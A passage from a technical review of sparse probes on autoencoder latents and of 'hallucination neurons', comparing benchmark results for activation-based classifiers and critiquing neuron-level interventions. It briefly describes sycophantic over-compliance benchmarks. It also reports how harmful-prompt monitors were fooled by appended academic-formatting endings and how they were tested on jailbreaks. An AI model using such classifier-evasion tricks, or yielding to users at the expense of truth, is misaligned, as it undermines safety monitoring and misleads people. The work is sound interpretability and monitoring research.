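where g runs over the groups. This either sets all the weights in a group to zero or, in general, keeps them all. Two identical latents in the same group share the weight equally, as with the elastic net. Stability selection and knockoffs can also work on groups, which avoids rejecting both members of a pair because each makes the other unnecessary. Enkhbayar suggests testing groups first and then looking for individual latents within them.

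Groups suit unstable SAE latents well because the space a group spans can be reproducible even when its individual latents aren't. But the groups depend on the researcher's cutoff for how similar two latents must be. Clustering by correlation can also separate related latents. The Amazon latent has absorbed part of the company latent's function, so the two may never be active together and would end up in different groups. Comparing decoder directions could identify the relationship, because the Amazon latent's direction, c + m, has a cosine of about 0.71 with the company latent's direction, c.

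Deleting a group of latents and refitting the gate tests how much the gate depends on that group. If accuracy falls, the group provided information that a linear combination of the remaining latents could not replace. If accuracy doesn't fall, the latents that enter the new formula show where else the information was available, and the original list was one of several that would have worked.

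## Benchmark tests of what sparsity costs in accuracy

A sparse probe on SAE latents can be less accurate than a dense probe on the hidden state for two reasons. The latents leave out whatever the SAE fails to reconstruct, and the probe uses only a few of them. Most published comparisons change both the type of input and the number of inputs, so the accuracy gap they measure combines the two effects.

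### A test on 113 datasets

The largest comparison is by Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* They collected 113 yes/no classification datasets, with tasks ranging from easy ones, such as spotting the phrase "living room" in a sentence, to hard ones, such as telling whether a headline appeared on a newspaper's front page. They ran Gemma 2 9B on each text and saved the layer 20 hidden state at the last token.

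Each sparse probe was an L1 logistic regression fitted to the 16 or 128 latents whose average activations differed most between the two classes. The tests used three SAEs, with about 16,000, 131,000 and 1 million latents. The sparse probes were compared with five classifiers trained on the original coordinates: logistic regression with a ridge penalty, logistic regression on the directions of greatest variance, nearest neighbours, boosted decision trees (XGBoost) and small neural networks.

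The last three of these methods are non-linear, but with plenty of data the dense logistic regression had the best test score more often than any other method. Replacing an opaque classifier with a weighted sum therefore seems to lose little accuracy in detecting concepts. The remaining question is how much accuracy is lost by keeping only a few terms in the sum.

Kantamneni and colleagues tested whether adding sparse probes helps someone who already has the five baselines. For each dataset, they picked the method with the highest AUROC on validation data and recorded its AUROC on test data, first with the baselines alone and then with the sparse probes added. Suppose logistic regression scores 0.90 on validation data and 0.89 on test data, while a sparse probe scores 0.91 and 0.87. Adding the sparse probe then lowers the recorded AUROC from 0.89 to 0.87. Comparing the best sparse probe with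 the best dense one directly on test data would have favored the SAEs, because with enough sparse probes to try, one will do well by luck.

| Condition | Range tested | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Ample, balanced data | up to 1,024 examples | sparse probe chosen on 14 of 113 datasets; slight average loss |
| Scarce data | 2 to 1,024 examples | no average gain |
| Class imbalance | 5 to 95 per cent positive | no average gain |
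| Wrong labels | 0 to 50 per cent flipped | no average gain |
| Shifted data | 8 datasets | dense probe usually better |

In the last two conditions, the validation data are misleading, so a single sparse probe is compared directly with dense logistic regression.

The toolkit test may be unfair to sparse probes, as Kantamneni and colleagues concede, because each extra candidate is another chance to pick a probe that did well on validation data by accident. But dense probes also did better in a direct comparison of the best probes of each kind. The researchers repeated every test on Llama 3.1 8B except the one on shifted data, and again found no average gain from sparse probes.

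On almost all datasets, accuracy rose as the probe used more latents. SAEs that allowed more latents to be active on each token also produced better probes, but the SAE's total number of latents hardly mattered. The settings that make a five-line gate easy to read therefore also make it less accurate.

### Shifted data

Kantamneni and colleagues tested probes on data that differed from the training set, with changes such as translating the texts or replacing historical figures with cartoon characters. The sparse probes often declined more than the dense ones. Sparse probes had been expected to do best on such data, because a probe that uses a few meaningful latents should be less able to fit accidental patterns in the training data than a dense probe with thousands of weights.

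They first suspected that the probes were relying on spurious latents. For three tasks, they had one language model describe the eight leading latents and another rank them by relevance to the task, putting the suspicious ones last. They then refitted the probe with fewer latents, starting from the top of the ranking. Going from eight latents to one raised the AUROC on shifted data by 0.024 for "living room" and by 0.052 for judging whether a sentence answers a question. On the third task, identifying politicians, pruning apparently cost 0.077. (The main text calls this change an increase, but it concludes that the task needs all eight latents, and the appendix counts the pruning as a failure.)

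These gains are small compared with the drop in performance caused by the shift. The best latent for "living room" had an AUROC of 0.99 on ordinary test data and 0.64 on French translations. Kantamneni and colleagues translated the phrase into 15 languages and found that the latent was most active on the English version and inactive on the French one. The latent was related to living rooms, but it was narrower than its description, which mentions living rooms and parlours but no limit on language.

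The same table shows the risk of pruning latents by their descriptions. The latent ranked last, described as responding to scientific equipment, had an AUROC of 0.648 on the French texts, slightly better than the living-room latent. Either the description is wrong or the test set has some accidental regularity. In both cases, deleting the latent because it sounded irrelevant would have removed the best single predictor.

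Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind had the same hope for sparse probes and reported similarly disappointing results in 2025. They trained probes to detect harmful intent in prompts to Gemma 2 9B. The training data included jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safeguards, and harmless requests about harmful text, such as asking how many words it contains. The shifted test set had 3,850 examples from other datasets, with jailbreaks and harmless requests that were not in the training data.

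The dense probe had an AUROC of 1.0 on ordinary validation data and 0.999 on shifted data. A probe on the best single latent couldn't fit the training set. With roughly 5 to 20 latents, the sparse probes became nearly perfect on ordinary data but remained clearly worse than the dense probe on shifted data. Training the SAE further on chat conversations closed about half of that gap.

Smith and colleagues also ran an experiment that separates the two costs. They trained a dense linear probe on the SAE's reconstruction of the hidden state, so the probe's only disadvantage was the information the SAE had lost. It scored 0.0018 lower than a probe on the original state on ordinary test data, and 0.048 lower on shifted data. Part of the cost therefore comes from the SAE, whatever the length of the list, and a gate's designer who tests only on familiar prompts could easily miss it.

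In 2024, Bricken, Marcus and colleagues at Anthropic reported the main contrary result in *Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers*. They trained probes to detect prompts about biological weapons, then tested them on prompts translated into languages such as Korean and Hebrew or encoded as base64. The living-room latent had failed on translated text, but on this test set the probe on latents had an AUROC of 0.96, against 0.90 for the probe on coordinates.

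The difference has several possible reasons. A dangerous topic leaves more traces in a prompt than one English phrase does. The Anthropic SAE was also trained on a mix with 90 per cent biology data, and the probe had an L1 penalty but no fixed limit on the number of latents. OpenAI researchers Tillman and Mossing tested a similar shift with GPT-4o in *Investigating Task-Specific Prompts and Sparse Autoencoders for Activation Monitoring* (2025). They trained probes for harassment and violence on English text and tested them on other languages. Their SAE had no special training for the task, and its probes generalised worse than ordinary last-token probes. The biology-heavy training data is therefore a plausible explanation for Anthropic's result, though nobody has tested it directly.

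### Pooling and the strength of the baseline

The studies also disagree about ordinary data. Bricken and colleagues found that latents slightly outperformed coordinates on their synthetic prompts but slightly underperformed them on prompts written by people. Tillman and Mossing found that probes on latents generally beat the standard probe on GPT-4o's hidden state. Both studies took each latent's maximum over the whole prompt, whereas Kantamneni and colleagues used only the last token in their main experiments.

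Max-pooling suits latents because they are usually zero, so a single active token sets the maximum. A hidden-state coordinate is nonzero at every token, so its maximum over a long prompt is usually the largest of many irrelevant fluctuations. Tillman and Mossing found that pooling greatly improved their probes on latents but worsened those on coordinates.

So a comparison between pooled latents and last-token coordinates gives only the latents access to the whole prompt. Kantamneni and colleagues corrected this with a probe that learns how to pool coordinates. It has two learned vectors, q and v, and computes

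s = Σₜ aₜ · (hₜ · v), with aₜ = exp(hₜ · q) / Σᵤ exp(hᵤ · q)

where hₜ is the hidden state at token t. The vector v scores each token, and q determines how much weight each score gets. If q picks out one token strongly, the probe practically ignores the rest.

They compared the methods on a sample of 60 datasets, using 128 latents:

| Latent probes | Dense probes | Latent probes win |
|---|---|---|
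| last token | last token | 2.2% |
| max-pooled | last token | 19.6% |
| best of last token and pooled | best of last token and learned pooling | 8.7% |

Pooling made the latents look much better, but a stronger baseline removed more than half of the improvement. The three percentages are consistent with 1 win out of 46 datasets before pooling, 9 after pooling, and 4 against the stronger baseline. They therefore don't seem to cover the whole sample, and with so few wins, a few datasets could change the result.

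Tillman and Mossing had no baseline with learned pooling, which could account for much of their more favourable result. They did test another way to gather information at the last token, by appending a question, such as whether the passage contains violence, and probing the hidden state after it. This *prompted probing* uses a dense probe and no SAE, yet it needed the fewest labelled examples and matched the probes on latents when data were plentiful. It does require extra computation for every question. Their best latent probes used about 1,000 of the SAE's 512,000 latents, which is sparse but still too many to read as a formula. For harassment, 10 latents were competitive when there was enough training data.

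Pooling doesn't always help. On film reviews, Tillman and Mossing found that max-pooled latents did worse than last-token methods when data were scarce, probably because the last token already summarised the sentiment and the other tokens added noise. Smith and colleagues found that pooling helped only slightly for harmful intent. They suspect the model gathers this information at the token that ends the user's message.

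Pooling can't explain every disagreement. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) surveyed 138 studies and compared the results of Kantamneni and colleagues with those of a positive study by Gallifant and colleagues. Both studies examined pooling, so its presence alone can't account for their different results. The survey concludes only that how the baseline is built matters, and that attributing the whole difference to it would require both studies to use the same model, data, latents and classifier. That seems right. The experiment with learned pooling shows that a weak baseline can produce an apparent advantage for latents, but it doesn't prove that this happened at Anthropic or OpenAI.

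### Choosing the latent

How the researcher chooses the latents can matter more than anything else. The detection half of *AxBench* tests this with 500 concepts taken from the published descriptions of SAE latents. For each concept, a language model wrote 144 training examples and about 72 test examples. Some of the negative test examples were deliberately difficult and used a related word in a different sense. These are the average AUROCs for two layers each of Gemma 2 2B and 9B:

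| Method | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Difference between class averages | 0.942 |
| Dense linear probe | 0.940 |
| One latent, chosen with the training examples | 0.917 |
| Word counts | 0.914 |
| One latent, chosen by its description | 0.695 |

A single latent chosen from its description alone scores 0.245 below the dense probe. Choosing the latent with labelled examples closes about nine-tenths of that gap. The low score is therefore due far more to bad descriptions than to the limits of a single latent, so labelled examples are the better basis for choosing a gate's latents.

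A classifier that uses only word counts, not hidden states, does almost as well as the best latent, so many of these concepts must be recognisable from vocabulary alone. A benefit label probably could not be predicted that way.

AUROC also does not show how far F1 can fall when positives are rare, as they often are for gates. *AxBench* includes a test that adds 3,600 negative examples, which reduces positives to about 1 per cent of the data. At layer 10 of Gemma 2 2B, the F1 of the dense probe dropped from 0.91 to 0.68, and that of the latent chosen by description dropped from 0.77 to 0.28. The latent's score of 0.77 on balanced data was only 0.10 above the F1 of a classifier that always answers "yes".

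### What the short list reveals

The same studies give examples of how readable latents can be useful despite their lower accuracy. Smith and colleagues noticed that one of the best latents for detecting harmful intent responded to question marks, because only their harmless examples contained questions. They corrected this and other formatting differences before the main experiment. These corrections also helped the dense probe, so the reported gap may understate the practical value of the latents.

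Bricken and colleagues found a latent with a large negative weight that responded to instructions about academic formatting. In the synthetic training data, such instructions appeared mainly in harmless prompts. To test whether this was a real weakness, they wrote three endings that activated the latent, such as a request for an abstract and keywords in italics, and added each to 300 harmful prompts. Both the probe on latents and the dense probe on coordinates classified almost all of the 900 resulting prompts as harmless. Looking for weaknesses using the dense probe's largest weights did not reveal this shared flaw, and instead suggested endings such as "Thanks so much for your help!", which rarely worked.

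A short list of latents can also show that a benchmark score is meaningless. In Kantamneni and colleagues' data, a single latent described as responding to mathematical notation had an AUROC of about 0.99 on three different news topics, but it seems to track the length of the text. Another latent distinguished human writing from ChatGPT's with an AUROC of 0.82, but it responded mainly to punctuation, and the ChatGPT texts more often ended in a full stop.

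However, Kantamneni and colleagues found the full-stop problem without an SAE. When they ran the dense probe on more than 2.5 million tokens of general text, the highest-scoring tokens were mostly punctuation marks. They also used the dense probe to find wrong labels in CoLA, a dataset of sentences labeled grammatical or ungrammatical. This weakens the case for SAEs, but this method gives one ranking of tokens for the whole probe, while a sparse formula has a separate term for each latent that someone can investigate or delete.

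CoLA also provides weak evidence that extreme sparsity can help when labels are wrong. A vote by three language models on 1,000 sentences disagreed with a quarter of the original labels. On these disputed sentences, a classifier based on one latent agreed with the vote most often, followed by a 128-latent probe and then dense logistic regression. A single latent has little capacity to fit mistakes in its training labels. But all three classifiers had about the same accuracy over the full set, so the single-latent classifier must have done worse on the undisputed sentences.

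### Newer autoencoders

Most of these studies used SAEs from 2024, and better ones might change the result. Kantamneni and colleagues compared eight SAE designs published between October 2023 and December 2024. Probes trained on the newer designs did slightly better, but the trend wasn't statistically significant.

Such small improvements are hard to measure. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) examined the standard tests for SAEs and found that probing on the 113 datasets was the most reliable. For a fixed SAE on Gemma 2 2B, average accuracy was 0.763 with one latent and 0.800 with five, and repeating the test changed these numbers very little. But retraining the SAEs changed which one scored best. When Chanin compared four variants of one design using probes with 16 latents, a different variant came first with each of three training seeds. If each variant is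 trained only once, the best score may therefore be due to chance.

Better reconstruction doesn't guarantee better probes. *Rational Sparse Autoencoder* (2026) describes a method that reduces the reconstruction error of existing SAEs. On eight tasks with a small Pythia model, probes on all the latents averaged 93.69 per cent accuracy before the method was applied and 93.71 per cent after. Because these probes could use every latent, the result doesn't show whether probes limited to a few latents improved.

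Smith and colleagues couldn't tell whether the gap arose because their SAEs had failed to learn harmful intent or because harmful intent isn't one of the model's basic concepts. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) removes this ambiguity by using artificial hidden states built by adding up known directions, where every concept to be detected is one of those directions. Dense logistic regression had an average F1 of 0.974, compared with about 0.88 for the best SAE. Vague or complicated concepts can't explain this gap, so at least some of the accuracy loss comes from how SAEs are trained and could in principle disappear.

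*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) reports a worse result from another artificial test, in which SAEs recovered only 9 per cent of the true features. If SAEs miss as many features in real models, a sparse probe will often have no latent for the condition it is meant to detect and will have to approximate it with other latents.

At least one result from outside language models goes in the other direction. *SAEBER* describes probes on a protein-design network that classify designs as virulent or benign. The best probe on latents had an AUROC of 0.817, 0.054 higher than the probe on raw activations. But the dataset had only 275 sequences, and the stated uncertainty of ±0.10 is almost twice the difference.

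The 2025 conclusion that SAE latents have no general accuracy advantage over a well-built dense probe therefore still holds for language models. The loss in accuracy from using SAE latents ranges from negligible to severe, depending on the concept, the number of latents and how much the new data differ from the training data.

### Detecting a concept and deciding when to intervene

All of these benchmarks test whether a probe can detect some property of a text. A gate has to predict whether an edit will improve the output, which depends on what the model would have done without the edit. For example, Smith and colleagues label harmful prompts as harmful whether or not the model refuses them. These labels suit a detector of harmful intent, but if they were used to mark which prompts would benefit from steering the model towards refusal, they would be wrong for every harmful prompt that the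 model already refuses.

Suppose 100 out of 1,000 prompts are harmful and the model refuses 90 of them unaided. Steering can help with only the other 10. A perfect detector of harmful intent fires on all 100, so its precision as a predictor of whether steering helps is 10 per cent. Its AUROC for the same prediction is still about 0.95 (counting ties as half), because it ranks the 900 harmless prompts below those 10.

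The harm from the 90 unnecessary edits depends on the intervention. Strengthening a refusal that would have happened anyway may do no harm, but patching the model on a question it would have answered correctly can ruin the answer. AUROC doesn't measure this difference, so two gates with equal scores can have quite different effects on the model's output.

Sparsity may reduce accuracy by a different amount when a probe predicts whether an intervention will help than when it detects a concept. Whether an intervention helps could depend mostly on one easily detected condition, in which case a gate with two latents might lose almost no accuracy. It could also depend on how well the model knows a particular fact and how early it retrieves it, which may not correspond to any short list of latents. The dense probes of Mehrafarin and Konstas suggest that hidden states contain linear information about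 whether a patch will lead to a correct answer. It is not yet known how much of that information a sparse probe would keep, and results from 113 concept datasets can't settle this.

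## Hallucination neurons: a sparse-probe finding and its re-test

A language model *hallucinates* when it presents something false as fact. In *H-Neurons*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025) used an L1 probe to look for the MLP neurons involved. They report that fewer than 0.1 per cent of a model's neurons are enough to predict hallucinations, and that the same neurons make the model go along with the user too readily. Other researchers have since repeated the probing and parts of the intervention, with mixed results.

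### Measuring a neuron's contribution

The output of an MLP is a sum of vectors, one for each neuron. Neuron j adds zⱼ·uⱼ, where zⱼ is its activation at the current token and uⱼ is a fixed vector learned in training. A neuron with a high activation can still add very little if uⱼ is short. Gao and colleagues therefore used a measure called CETT, which divides the length of the neuron's vector by the length of the whole output:

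cⱼ = ‖zⱼuⱼ‖ / ‖z₁u₁ + z₂u₂ + …‖

If zⱼ is 2, uⱼ has length 0.5 and the output has length 20, the contribution is 0.05.

CETT measures only a neuron's contribution to the MLP's output, although Gao and colleagues describe it as a measure of causal efficacy. A neuron can add a lot to that output without affecting the answer if no later layer uses what it adds. CETT also ignores the sign of the activation, and a neuron's CETT score can rise merely because the rest of the output has shrunk.

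### Contrasting true and false answers

The training questions came from TriviaQA, a collection of general-knowledge questions with short answers. Gao and colleagues had the model answer each question ten times with some randomness. They kept 1,000 questions that it got right every time and 1,000 that it got wrong every time without ever declining to answer. This removed questions where a wrong answer might have been due to chance.

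GPT-4o then marked the words in each response that contained the actual answer, because a phrase such as "the answer is" can't be true or false. For every neuron, Gao and colleagues averaged the contribution over the answer tokens and, separately, over the other tokens. Each response therefore gave two training examples. Only the answer tokens of false responses got the label "yes". The other examples were there to stop the probe from choosing neurons that respond to any factual claim, or to the general wording of a response. (One formula in the paper has the labels for true and false answers the other way round, presumably a misprint.)

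A weakness of this contrast is that questions a model always gets wrong are likely to concern more obscure subjects than questions it always gets right. A neuron that responds to unfamiliar names could therefore separate the two groups well without helping to produce false answers.

### Why L1, and how strong a penalty

Gao and colleagues chose a linear probe so that each neuron would have a weight they could interpret. They added an L1 penalty because they expected a small group of neurons to drive hallucinations. Evidence for this has to come from how well the selected neurons predict hallucinations, not from how few there are, because a strong enough L1 penalty always selects only a few.

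Gao and colleagues tried several penalty strengths. For each one, they added the probe's accuracy on held-out data to the model's TriviaQA performance with the selected neurons suppressed, and they kept the strength with the highest total. Too strong a penalty leaves relevant neurons off the list, while too weak a penalty includes neurons that the model needs for ordinary language, and suppressing those does damage. Because the selection already takes the effect of an intervention into account, if suppressing the final list leaves TriviaQA performance intact, that is partly a result of how they chose the list.

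The hallucination neurons, or H-neurons, are the ones with positive weights. In Llama 3.1 8B, which has 32 layers with 14,336 MLP neurons each, 0.1 per cent would be about 459 neurons.

Gao and colleagues tested the probes on one response per question, with equal numbers of true and false answers. On TriviaQA, the probe for Mistral-7B was right 78.4 per cent of the time, compared with 61.7 per cent for a probe on the same number of random neurons. The probe on the selected neurons also did better on two question sets not used in training, BioASQ (biomedicine) and NQ-Open (questions that people typed into a search engine). For Gemma 3 4B, the advantage over random neurons was about 15 percentage points on TriviaQA and BioASQ and 11 on NQ-Open.

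In one test with invented entities, accuracy for Llama 3.1 8B was 43.1 per cent, which is worse than guessing if the classes were balanced there too. A probe that mainly detects unfamiliar subjects might fail in this way, since invented entities are all unfamiliar, but a single score can't confirm this.

### Scaling the neurons

To find out what the neurons do, Gao and colleagues multiplied their activations by a factor between 0 and 3 while the model ran. Each neuron supplies only a tiny part of the MLP's output, so doubling its activation roughly doubles its contribution. They measured the effect on four benchmarks:

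| Benchmark | Situation | What counts as compliance |
|---|---|---|
| FalseQA | a question with a false premise | answering without correcting the premise |
| FaithEval | a passage with invented facts | adopting the invented facts |
| Sycophancy | the user doubts a correct answer | switching to a wrong answer |
| Jailbreak | 390 harmful requests, worded to get around safeguards | giving harmful information |

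Amplifying the neurons generally made the models more compliant. Gao and colleagues conclude that the neurons drive *over-compliance*, a tendency to give users what they ask for at the expense of truth or safety. On this view, a model hallucinates because it tends to supply an answer even when it lacks the knowledge to answer correctly.

The selection procedure does not fully support this explanation. Gao and colleagues removed refusals from the training data, so the model had answered every question in it. The probe learned to separate right answers from wrong ones, both of which are compliant. A neuron for willingness to answer would appear on the list only if it were more active when the model lacks the knowledge. That is possible, but comparing false answers with honest refusals would have tested it more directly.

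The benchmarks also can't establish that the neurons cause factual errors, because a model that gives in more easily when a user objects might make no more mistakes on ordinary trivia. Gao and colleagues write that simply suppressing or amplifying the neurons isn't enough for effective control, since reducing hallucinations has to be balanced against keeping the model helpful.

The probes also did better than guessing on the corresponding base models, which had not yet been trained to follow instructions. Instruction training changed the selected neurons' weights relatively little. The signal therefore seems to be present before instruction training, though this doesn't show that the neurons produce hallucinations at that stage.

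### Five diagnostics

Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, re-tested the finding. They distinguish two claims that are easy to run together: that a list of neurons predicts hallucinations, and that hallucination is located in those particular neurons. They propose five checks:

| Check | Procedure | Sign of a problem |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation | find each selected neuron's closest match among the unselected ones | more than about 30% have a match with a correlation above 0.7 in size |
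| Stability | refit the probe on at least five resampled training sets | average overlap between lists below 0.7 |
| L1 against L2 | refit with a ridge (L2) penalty and take equally many top-ranked neurons | less than 50% agreement |
| Intervention | scale the selected neurons, and random neurons from the same layers | no separate threshold |
| Other data and models | select neurons again on each dataset and model | overlap at or near zero |

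Overlap here is the *Jaccard index*, the number of neurons on both lists divided by the number on at least one. Cavus and colleagues say their thresholds are practical guidelines without a theoretical basis.

Their study differs from the original in several ways that affect the comparison:

| | Gao and colleagues | Cavus and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Models | six, from the Mistral, Gemma and Llama families | Gemma 3 4B and its medical version, MedGemma 4B |
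| Training questions | 2,000 after filtering | 2,000 per dataset before filtering |
| Refusals | removed | counted as wrong |
| Penalty | tuned | fixed |
| Detection compared with | random neurons | a constant answer |
| Scaling measured by | compliance | correct answers |

Cavus and colleagues call their labels stricter because they judge whole responses and keep only questions with ten right or ten wrong answers, but Gao and colleagues had used the same ten-out-of-ten rule. Counting refusals as wrong makes the label looser, because a question the model always declined to answer would count as a hallucination.

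### Detection holds up, but the list doesn't

The probes selected very few neurons and still predicted well on two of the three datasets. These are the results for Gemma 3 4B, which has 348,160 MLP neurons:

| Dataset | Neurons selected | AUROC | Correlated above 0.7 | Overlap between refits | Agreement with L2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 10 | 0.820 | 7 of 10 | 0.47 | 1 of 10 |
| BioASQ | 8 | 0.974 | 8 of 8 | 0.69 | 2 of 8 |
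| NQ-Open | 4 | 0.628 | 4 of 4 | 0.45 | 0 of 4 |

(The TriviaQA figures come from a repeat run. The main run selected 9 neurons and had an AUROC of 0.811.) MedGemma showed the same pattern, with AUROCs of 0.735, 0.955 and 0.612.

Cavus and colleagues state that their detection results on TriviaQA and BioASQ exceed the original ones, but the numbers aren't comparable. They subtract 0.5 from an AUROC, whereas the original figures are differences in accuracy between selected and random neurons. Their results confirm that a handful of neurons can predict hallucinations, but without a comparison to random neurons, they don't show that the selected ones predict better than others would.

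All three checks on the list of selected neurons indicate a problem. The probe had left out a close match for 19 of the 22 neurons, and an L1 penalty chooses more or less arbitrarily among closely matched neurons. The ridge probe mostly ranked other neurons at the top.

How severe the instability is depends on what the overlap is compared with. Two lists of ten with an overlap of 0.47 share about six neurons, while the 0.7 threshold requires about eight. Two random lists of ten out of 348,160 would almost never share one. Vaddi and Vaddi (2026), in *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?*, found nearly the same average overlap, 0.467, when they retrained their own probes with different random seeds, and they took it as evidence of a genuine signal. The lists can be unstable and still reflect a genuine signal, because many different lists can capture the same signal.

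The correlation check would be more informative with a baseline, but Cavus and colleagues don't report how many randomly chosen neurons have a match above 0.7. If most of them do, the correlations reflect MLPs or CETT more than the selected neurons. CETT could produce some of the correlation itself, because it divides all contributions in a layer by the same number. When a layer's output is small, every neuron in that layer appears to contribute more. The L2 check isn't independent evidence, because a ridge probe spreads its weight over correlated neurons, which lowers each one's rank.

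### How many neurons would do?

A study of medical question answering provides stronger evidence that other neurons would work too. *Readable but Not Controllable* (Vankadaru, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) probed one layer in each of four models and varied the number of neurons each probe used. Selected neurons beat random ones mainly when the probe used fewer than about 50. With about 300, random neurons did just as well.

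They also compared CETT with the neurons' raw activations. The two measures' AUROCs were almost always within 0.003, but their lists of the 50 best neurons had only one to four neurons in common. The probes could evidently get the same information from almost entirely different neurons.

When Vankadaru and colleagues used an L1 penalty, the probe kept between 1,619 and 3,806 neurons, or 15 to 27 per cent of the layer. Cavus and colleagues got between 2 and 10 neurons from a whole model. The studies differ in penalty, scaling and number of examples, all of which affect how many neurons an L1 probe keeps. The 0.1 per cent figure therefore depends on the method and doesn't establish what share of a model's neurons is involved in hallucination.

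The signal may be less widely spread than the medical result suggests. The researchers pooled four datasets on which the models had very different error rates. Meditron-7B gave false answers to 74 per cent of the questions in one medical exam dataset and to 5 per cent in a set of automatically generated questions about research papers. A probe could therefore do well on the pooled data by recognising which dataset a question came from, which is probably easy to read from many neurons. The probe for Meditron had an AUROC of 0.796 on the pooled data, but probes trained and tested within each of the two exam datasets reached only 0.61 and 0.58. The problem is smaller for Llama 3.1 8B, where the AUROCs within single datasets were between 0.79 and 0.97.

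### Other subjects

The H-neurons for different datasets overlap only partly. In Gemma, the TriviaQA and BioASQ lists shared four neurons, TriviaQA and NQ-Open shared one, and BioASQ and NQ-Open shared none. Neuron 4146 in layer 16 appeared on both the TriviaQA and BioASQ lists for Gemma and on the BioASQ list for MedGemma, so it would be a natural neuron to test alone. Cavus and colleagues calculate that the probability of sharing four neurons by chance is about 2 in 10¹⁷. But this assumes that each probe's selection is random across all 348,160 neurons, and almost any bias the probes share, such as one toward neurons whose contribution varies a lot, would make that assumption false.

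The probes' predictions transferred between datasets better than the lists of neurons did. The TriviaQA probe had an AUROC of 0.868 on BioASQ and 0.721 on NQ-Open. The BioASQ probe had an AUROC of 0.626 on TriviaQA, so it ranked the answers slightly better than chance. But its *balanced accuracy*, the average of its accuracies on the two classes, was 0.502, so classifying the answers with its original threshold was almost no better than chance. A gate built on this probe would need a new threshold for each kind of question.

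Vaddi and Vaddi tested five models on a wider range of subjects, including law, finance, moral judgement and computer code. The probes had an average AUROC of 0.783 on the subject they were trained on and 0.563 on other subjects. Some did worse than chance on a new subject. In one model, a probe trained on code had an AUROC of 0.21 on moral questions. Vaddi and Vaddi infer that different subjects involve different hallucination mechanisms, and even that some neurons signal errors in one subject and correct answers in another.

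A simpler explanation is that the probe may be detecting which answer the model gives. Several of their tasks have only a few possible answers, such as whether a piece of code is vulnerable, and they count every wrong answer as a hallucination. If a model answers "yes" too often, most of its errors will be "yes" answers, so a probe can predict errors by detecting "yes". On a task where the model answers "no" too often, the same probe would be wrong more often than right.

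### Does suppressing the neurons help?

If the neurons cause hallucinations, suppressing them should reduce the number of false answers. Cavus and colleagues set them to zero and counted correct answers to 500 questions, repeating the test with five random seeds:

| | Unchanged | H-neurons suppressed | H-neurons doubled | Random neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, TriviaQA | 49.6% | 47.2% | 49.0% | 48.2% |
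| MedGemma, BioASQ | 48.6% | 47.7% | 46.7% | 50.4% |

Suppressing the neurons lowered accuracy by 2.4 points on TriviaQA and 0.9 on BioASQ. Cavus and colleagues regard this as confirmation that the neurons have a causal effect. The drop is some evidence that they affect the answers, but if they mainly produced errors, we would expect suppressing them to raise accuracy. Doubling their activity also lowered accuracy, which suggests that any disturbance may do slight damage.

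The result is harder to interpret because refusals were counted as wrong answers. Suppose a model gets 50 of 100 questions right and 50 wrong. After suppression, it gets 48 right and 40 wrong and declines to answer 12. Accuracy has fallen, but so has the number of hallucinations, as Gao and colleagues would predict. Counting the 12 refusals as wrong hides the second drop.

The evidence that the selected neurons matter more than random ones is also weak. On TriviaQA, suppressing them lowered accuracy by only one point more than suppressing random neurons did. The significance tests compare suppression with the unchanged model, not with suppressing random neurons. On BioASQ, the drop of 0.9 points is four or five questions out of 500, so the reported p-value of 0.026 probably comes from pooling the five repetitions. If the repetitions reused the same questions, they aren't independent, and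 the p-value is too low.

Other attempts found even smaller effects. When Vaddi and Vaddi suppressed H-neurons in three models, the rate of false answers rose by 0.19 percentage points, well within chance. Tripling the neurons' activity had no clear effect either. In the medical study, scaling the selected neurons changed the output by 0.012 on average, compared with 0.008 for random neurons, and the 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference included zero. None of the 16 combinations of model and dataset showed a significant advantage for targeted steering, though some contained too few false answers for a good test.

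The best evidence in favour comes from made-up references. Chen, Quan and colleagues (2026), in *Where Fake Citations Are Made*, asked Qwen2.5-32B for academic references and checked each part separately. They selected neurons for each part with an elastic net, applied stability selection with 20 half-samples and a 60 per cent threshold, and kept only neurons with positive weights. The procedure deals with some of the instability that Cavus and colleagues found. It left between 30 and 224 neurons per part, out of about 1.77 million. The table gives the share of correct entries when they suppressed the neurons for that part:

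| Part of the reference | Unchanged | Selected neurons suppressed | Random neurons suppressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Title | 76.3% | 82.8% | 59.9% |
| Authors | 17.5% | 23.7% | 15.3% |
| Year | 48.5% | 46.5% | 40.8% |
| Venue | 41.2% | 35.1% | 35.2% |
| DOI (a permanent identifier) | 54.6% | 55.2% | 49.1% |

Titles and authors improved by more than six points, but years and venues got worse. Each condition covers only about 100 references, so six points is about six references. Across the five parts, the advantage over random suppression was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.062).

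In the random control, suppressing at most a few hundred of the 1.77 million neurons cut title accuracy by 16 points. This is puzzling, because suppressing so few random neurons should hardly matter, and it had little effect in Vaddi and Vaddi's experiments. Either the results are very noisy or something else differed between the conditions. Multiplying the title neurons by 4 had a far larger effect, cutting title accuracy to 4.7 per cent. But accuracy also collapsed for all the other parts, and Chen and colleagues didn't amplify random neurons for comparison, so the amplification may have damaged the model generally.

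### A signal without a unique location

Cavus and colleagues conclude that H-neurons predict hallucinations and have some causal effect, but that the signal isn't unique to them. The evidence that they predict hallucinations is good, at least for questions similar to the training data. The evidence that the signal isn't unique to them is also good, since quite different lists of neurons predict about equally well. The causal claim is much weaker for factual errors, where the effects are small, inconsistent in direction and hard to distinguish from those of random neurons. None of the re-tests repeated the four compliance benchmarks, so they neither confirm nor refute the original claim about over-compliance.

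The lack of a unique location could also explain the small effects, since suppressing a selected neuron leaves its close substitutes active. A better experiment would suppress groups of correlated neurons, compare them with random groups of the same size, and count refusals separately from false answers. Cavus and colleagues propose a related control for future work, which would choose comparison neurons that correlate strongly with the selected ones.

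## Experiments on whether predictive features control behaviour

The hallucination neurons predicted errors well, but scaling them barely changed factual answers. Other experiments compare prediction and control more directly by editing the features a probe selects and measuring the change in the model's output. In these experiments, the best predictors are often poor targets for editing.

### Good probes with bad rankings

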